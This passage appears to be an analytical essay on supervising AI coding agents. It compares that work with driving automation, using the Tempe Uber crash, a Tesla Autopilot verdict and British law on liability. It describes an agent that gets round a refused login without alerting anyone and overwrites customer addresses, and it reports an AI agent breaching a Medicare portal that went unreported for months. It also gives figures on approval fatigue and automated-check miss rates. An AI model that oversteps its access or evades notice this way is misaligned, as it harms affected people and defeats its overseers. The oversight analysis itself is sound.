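Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use up to early that year, when the product asked the user before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops), versus 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

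Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. The most common reason for an interruption, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which supports that interpretation. But the figures count only the times people stepped in, so they don't show how often users should have stepped in and didn't.

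Anthropic tested that more directly before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

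The new mode replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and testers in a practice environment risked less than people working on their own files. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepted the main point, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real". He noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions.

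Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found the same habit in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, did this more often than those who hadn't.

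The requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what code the file contains. A company also should not take a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

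These people are closer to level 2 drivers than to fallback-ready users, because they are supposed to check each action. Bainbridge would have predicted their results for anyone watching for a rare fault. Auto mode moves the user towards level 3. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who may not have looked at the work for some time.

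### When nothing looks wrong

Agents can also fail without any alert, leaving the overseer to find the mistake in work that appears finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two it had a defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

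Participants readily spotted the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six and seven people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

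People may pay closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty.

Outside the laboratory, a silent defect can spread widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an access control written by the agent of Lovable, a company whose product builds apps. It let in the people it should have kept out, and it shipped in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed. More time to take over would not have helped, because nobody knew they needed to. Passing tests can add to the problem. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated test results as a guarantee that the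 code was correct.

Agents sometimes stop on their own to ask for human input. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautioned that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Minutes to act, hours to catch up on

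Few of the driving numbers apply to an overseer at a desk. An extra 1.33 seconds to put down a phone makes little difference when the deadline is 15 minutes away. The finding that averages hide the slowest people does apply, so a company testing its on-call staff should count unanswered alerts separately from the response times for answered ones.

Driver monitoring transfers badly to overseeing AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements and heart rates, and neither reliably predicted who would catch a defect. The people who succeeded spent a smaller share of their time typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Software that rated overseers by their activity might therefore give the most careful ones low ratings.

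Driving and overseeing an agent differ most in the third step. A driver has to understand the road as it is now, while an agent's overseer may also have to reconstruct what the agent did earlier and why. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. The amount to reconstruct is also growing. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

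In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants who found a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task involving a single function. The engineer in the database migration has 15 minutes to respond to an agent that has been working for almost five hours. She probably could not diagnose a subtle fault in that time, but she could decide to put the website back on the old database, which requires much less understanding.

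Bainbridge allowed for manual shutdown on similar terms, where a process can safely be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She also suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. The engineer could similarly copy a few batches herself and rehearse the return to the old database before the night of the migration.

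## Whether a division of tasks settles who is responsible

After an accident, "who was responsible?" can mean who had the task, who could have prevented the harm, or who is legally liable. These may be different people.

Suppose the agent in the database migration gets round a refused login without alerting anyone and overwrites thousands of customers' addresses. The engineer had the task of taking over, but she couldn't have prevented the damage because she had no sign of it. The supplier could have built the agent to stop when a server refuses it, and the retailer could have kept spare logins out of its reach. Whether the customers can claim money from either company depends on contracts and national law.

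J3016 deals only with tasks. SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal" and repeats this beside its table of roles. One of the standard's stated purposes is to answer questions of scope in laws and regulations. A legislature can reasonably use the levels to define which vehicles a law covers, but using them to decide who pays or goes to prison requires a further argument.

*From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, a short paper on terminology by Fernández Llorca (2021), lacks that argument. It holds humans fully responsible at levels 1 and 2, suggests shared responsibility at level 3, and assigns humans no responsibility at levels 4 and 5. This fits a common intuition that whoever does the driving should be responsible for it. But the paper doesn't explain how to divide responsibility at level 3, and its rule for level 4 fails when the car is a prototype.

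### The Tempe crash

Uber was testing a prototype, a modified Volvo, in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat.

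The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera pointed at Vasquez. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
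| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
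| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to handle pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road.

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but it did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

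An alert 0.2 seconds before impact was useless as a request to intervene. The fastest average takeover time in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled was more than three times as long. But Vasquez's job was to monitor the drive without waiting for an alert. Uber's procedures told operators to watch the road and the system, with their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which are roughly a level 2 driver's duties. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

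While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her phone for the whole trip.

Uber, for its part, had removed several safeguards or never put them in place:

- About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
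- It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.
- It turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other.
- It had no safety division and no corporate safety plan.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but independent tests on a closed course also found that the standard car could stop in time or slow considerably. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made two changes that it could have made before the crash. It had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could run alongside its own driving system, and it had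 put a second operator back in the car.

### One prosecution

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The agency doesn't assign blame or legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

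Prosecutors divided responsibility much more sharply. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

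Vasquez's lawyers said the programme was playing on a different phone and that she was looking at a messaging app Uber employees used for work. If so, she was still not watching the road, but the distraction would have come partly from her employer. The lawyers also argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

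The NTSB described the intended level of the car's driving system as 4, since it was meant to drive a mapped route with no human help. Under J3016, it stayed at level 4 during testing. SAE International says it is incorrect to call such a feature level 2 "simply because on-road testing requires a test driver to supervise". The level is based on what the manufacturer intends to put into production, so it describes the role future passengers will have.

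The level therefore does not define the role of the person testing the car. Fernández Llorca's paper describes passengers in finished vehicles. Its scheme gives humans no responsibility at level 4, so applying it to Vasquez would mean she bore none, but she was not a passenger. Uber's operating procedures set her duties.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI agents. A company might try out an agent designed to run unattended and assign an employee to watch it for the first month. She would be instructed to supervise the agent even though, according to its product description, nobody needs to. After an accident, her instructions would be a better guide to her role than the product description.

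### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures in the same way, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

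Part of the Tempe case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone well. Uber decided how the software tracked pedestrians, when the car braked and how many people sat in it, but only Vasquez faced charges. However, she had more control in the final seconds than a person in a moral crumple zone typically has. She could see the road, she had a working brake pedal, and she had driven the route 73 times with the system on.

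There is also a good case for holding an overseer to a clearly assigned duty. Herzberg had no say in the test, and her safety depended on somebody watching the road. If operators could ignore that duty without consequence, assigning it would protect nobody. A definite duty is fairer to the operator than a vague one, because she knows what she must do and when she is off duty.

The NTSB reviewed research on supervising automation and concluded that humans are "very poor" at it and get worse as failures become rarer. Punishing one operator whose attention drifted won't do much to keep the next one attentive. The prosecution of Vasquez is easier to defend, because a person can choose not to watch a television programme. But Vasquez's responsibility doesn't excuse Uber, since the company could have been charged without letting the operator off.

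The overseers of AI agents will more often be at fault for inattention. When nearly everyone approves a dangerous command late in a session, as in Anthropic's test of Claude Code, it is hard to single out for blame the person who happened to be on duty.

### A jury splits the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility in a way that the Tempe prosecution could not. *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Florida on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

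Under J3016's definitions, McGee clearly failed at his task, because the driver must watch the road at level 2 and he did not. In August 2025, a federal jury still put 33% of the fault on Tesla. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury evidently thought a manufacturer can share the fault for a crash even when the driver neglected his task.

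The award may be reversed on appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn it on 20 February 2026, according to Fintool's *Tesla Loses $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Appeal* (2026). (Tesla had not yet appealed, despite the headline.) Tesla then appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026, when several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), to any duty to install "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation, in a filing announced in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), disputes the punitive damages on the ground that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak on its own, since a company with a third of the fault could still have behaved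 badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation also argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and the punitive award depends much more on that point.

The Chamber's objection matters for AI agents too. If developers need only match their industry's standard safeguards, an overseer harmed because those safeguards are inadequate has little basis for a complaint. If developers must do more where the risk is obvious, a developer could be at fault for leaving out a safeguard that no competitor offers.

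### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has tried to settle responsibility by statute before self-driving cars arrive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. This condition excludes level 2 systems, however capable they are.

While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat may be a "user-in-charge". This person commits no offence if the vehicle drives illegally, for instance by speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, such as having valid insurance and making sure children wear seat belts. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it, order it to make changes or withdraw the authorisation.

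The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and gives it a set period. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity until the period ends, then becomes responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the controls. During the period, the vehicle must keep driving itself safely. It must also be able to deal safely with a user who never responds, an ability that J3016 makes optional at level 3.

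This arrangement is better than a division of tasks alone, because the law specifies when responsibility shifts and holds a company responsible for what happens until then. The arrangement still relies on the user to respond, and the takeover experiments suggest that some users will need far longer than others. The government said in June 2025 that it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested the immunity yet.

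Compensation works differently. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the injured person doesn't have to prove whether the software or the driver caused the crash.

Countries will probably continue to set their own rules on prosecution and compensation. The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved a global regulation on automated driving in June 2026, but UN vehicle regulations set the conditions for approving a vehicle and leave those matters to national law.

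### Moving liability as autonomy rises

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for interface, a European think tank, proposes something like the British approach for AI agents. It sorts agents into five levels by how general their tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and which outside tools the agent can reach. As the user loses control, liability moves to the developers, including both the company that trains the underlying model and the integrator that builds the software around it. The law would often hold them jointly responsible, so an injured person would not have to work out which one made the mistake.

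The brief is unclear about the level at which responsibility starts to shift away from users. In its summary, the shift starts at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain responsible up to level 3. The main text justifies this by stating that British users are liable when they are "in charge" of a vehicle. But the user-in-charge is the person who has the immunity, as the brief explains a few pages earlier.

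A single scale is also hard to apply. The retailer's migration agent has a narrow task and access to two servers, which suggests a low level, with the user liable. But it also works unsupervised for hours and chooses its own methods, which suggests a high level, with the developer liable. Which level fits depends largely on what "control" means, a word SAE International avoids because it is ambiguous.

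Soder and colleagues offer the levels as a guide for courts, not a formula, and some of their other proposals don't depend on the levels. They want developers to keep logs of what agents decide and insurers to pay victims first, as in Britain. They would also spell out what reasonable care requires of each party. For example, users would have to configure agents carefully, and developers would have to build in safeguards against misuse.

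### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what the scale leaves out. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

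OpenAI was the developer. If it was also running the agent for its own purposes, it was the user too, and a rule that moves liability from user to developer would make no difference. The rule would matter only if a customer had given the agent its task.

The Australian government was neither the agent's user nor its developer. It had not switched the agent on, could not supervise it, and would not have received a request to intervene. Its position was closer to Herzberg's than to Vasquez's. J3016 gives bystanders and other road users no role in operating the vehicle, but it makes signalling to them part of the driving task. Soder and colleagues similarly suggest identifiers for agents and clear signs that an agent is at work.

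The delay in telling the injured party may be the most important difference from a car crash. Somebody called the emergency services two minutes after the collision in Tempe. In Australia, the injured party did not learn of the incident for about three months, and until then it could not check for damage or claim for it. Logs that only the developer could read would not have solved this. Liability rules for agents also need a duty to tell the affected party by a deadline.

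### Calling an agent "supervised"

If liability depends on the level, developers have a reason to claim a low one. A company could sell an agent that works alone for hours, write "requires human supervision at all times" in the terms of use, and blame the customer for whatever goes wrong.

In British criminal law, a division of tasks can help settle who is responsible for a car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a system that needs a supervisor can't be authorised, so its user remains the driver and gets no immunity. This puts the manufacturer at a commercial disadvantage, because the Act restricts the marketing of unauthorised vehicles as self-driving. Soder and colleagues' proposal doesn't put the developer of an agent at a similar disadvantage.

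The label is less useful in a civil case. Tesla's system required supervision, but the jury still assigned the company a third of the fault, although the appeal could change that. Negligence depends largely on whether a careful company could have foreseen the harm. Developers have published evidence, some of it from their own tests, that people stop reading permission requests, so they would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen an inattentive overseer.

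A court could ask whether the product allowed the overseer to supervise the agent, rather than rely on the word "supervised". She would need an alert with enough information to judge it, time to respond, and a control that stopped the agent. If any of these was missing, the developer assigned her a task she couldn't perform, and the word "supervised" should not protect the developer. If she had all of them but was watching television, she bears considerable responsibility herself.
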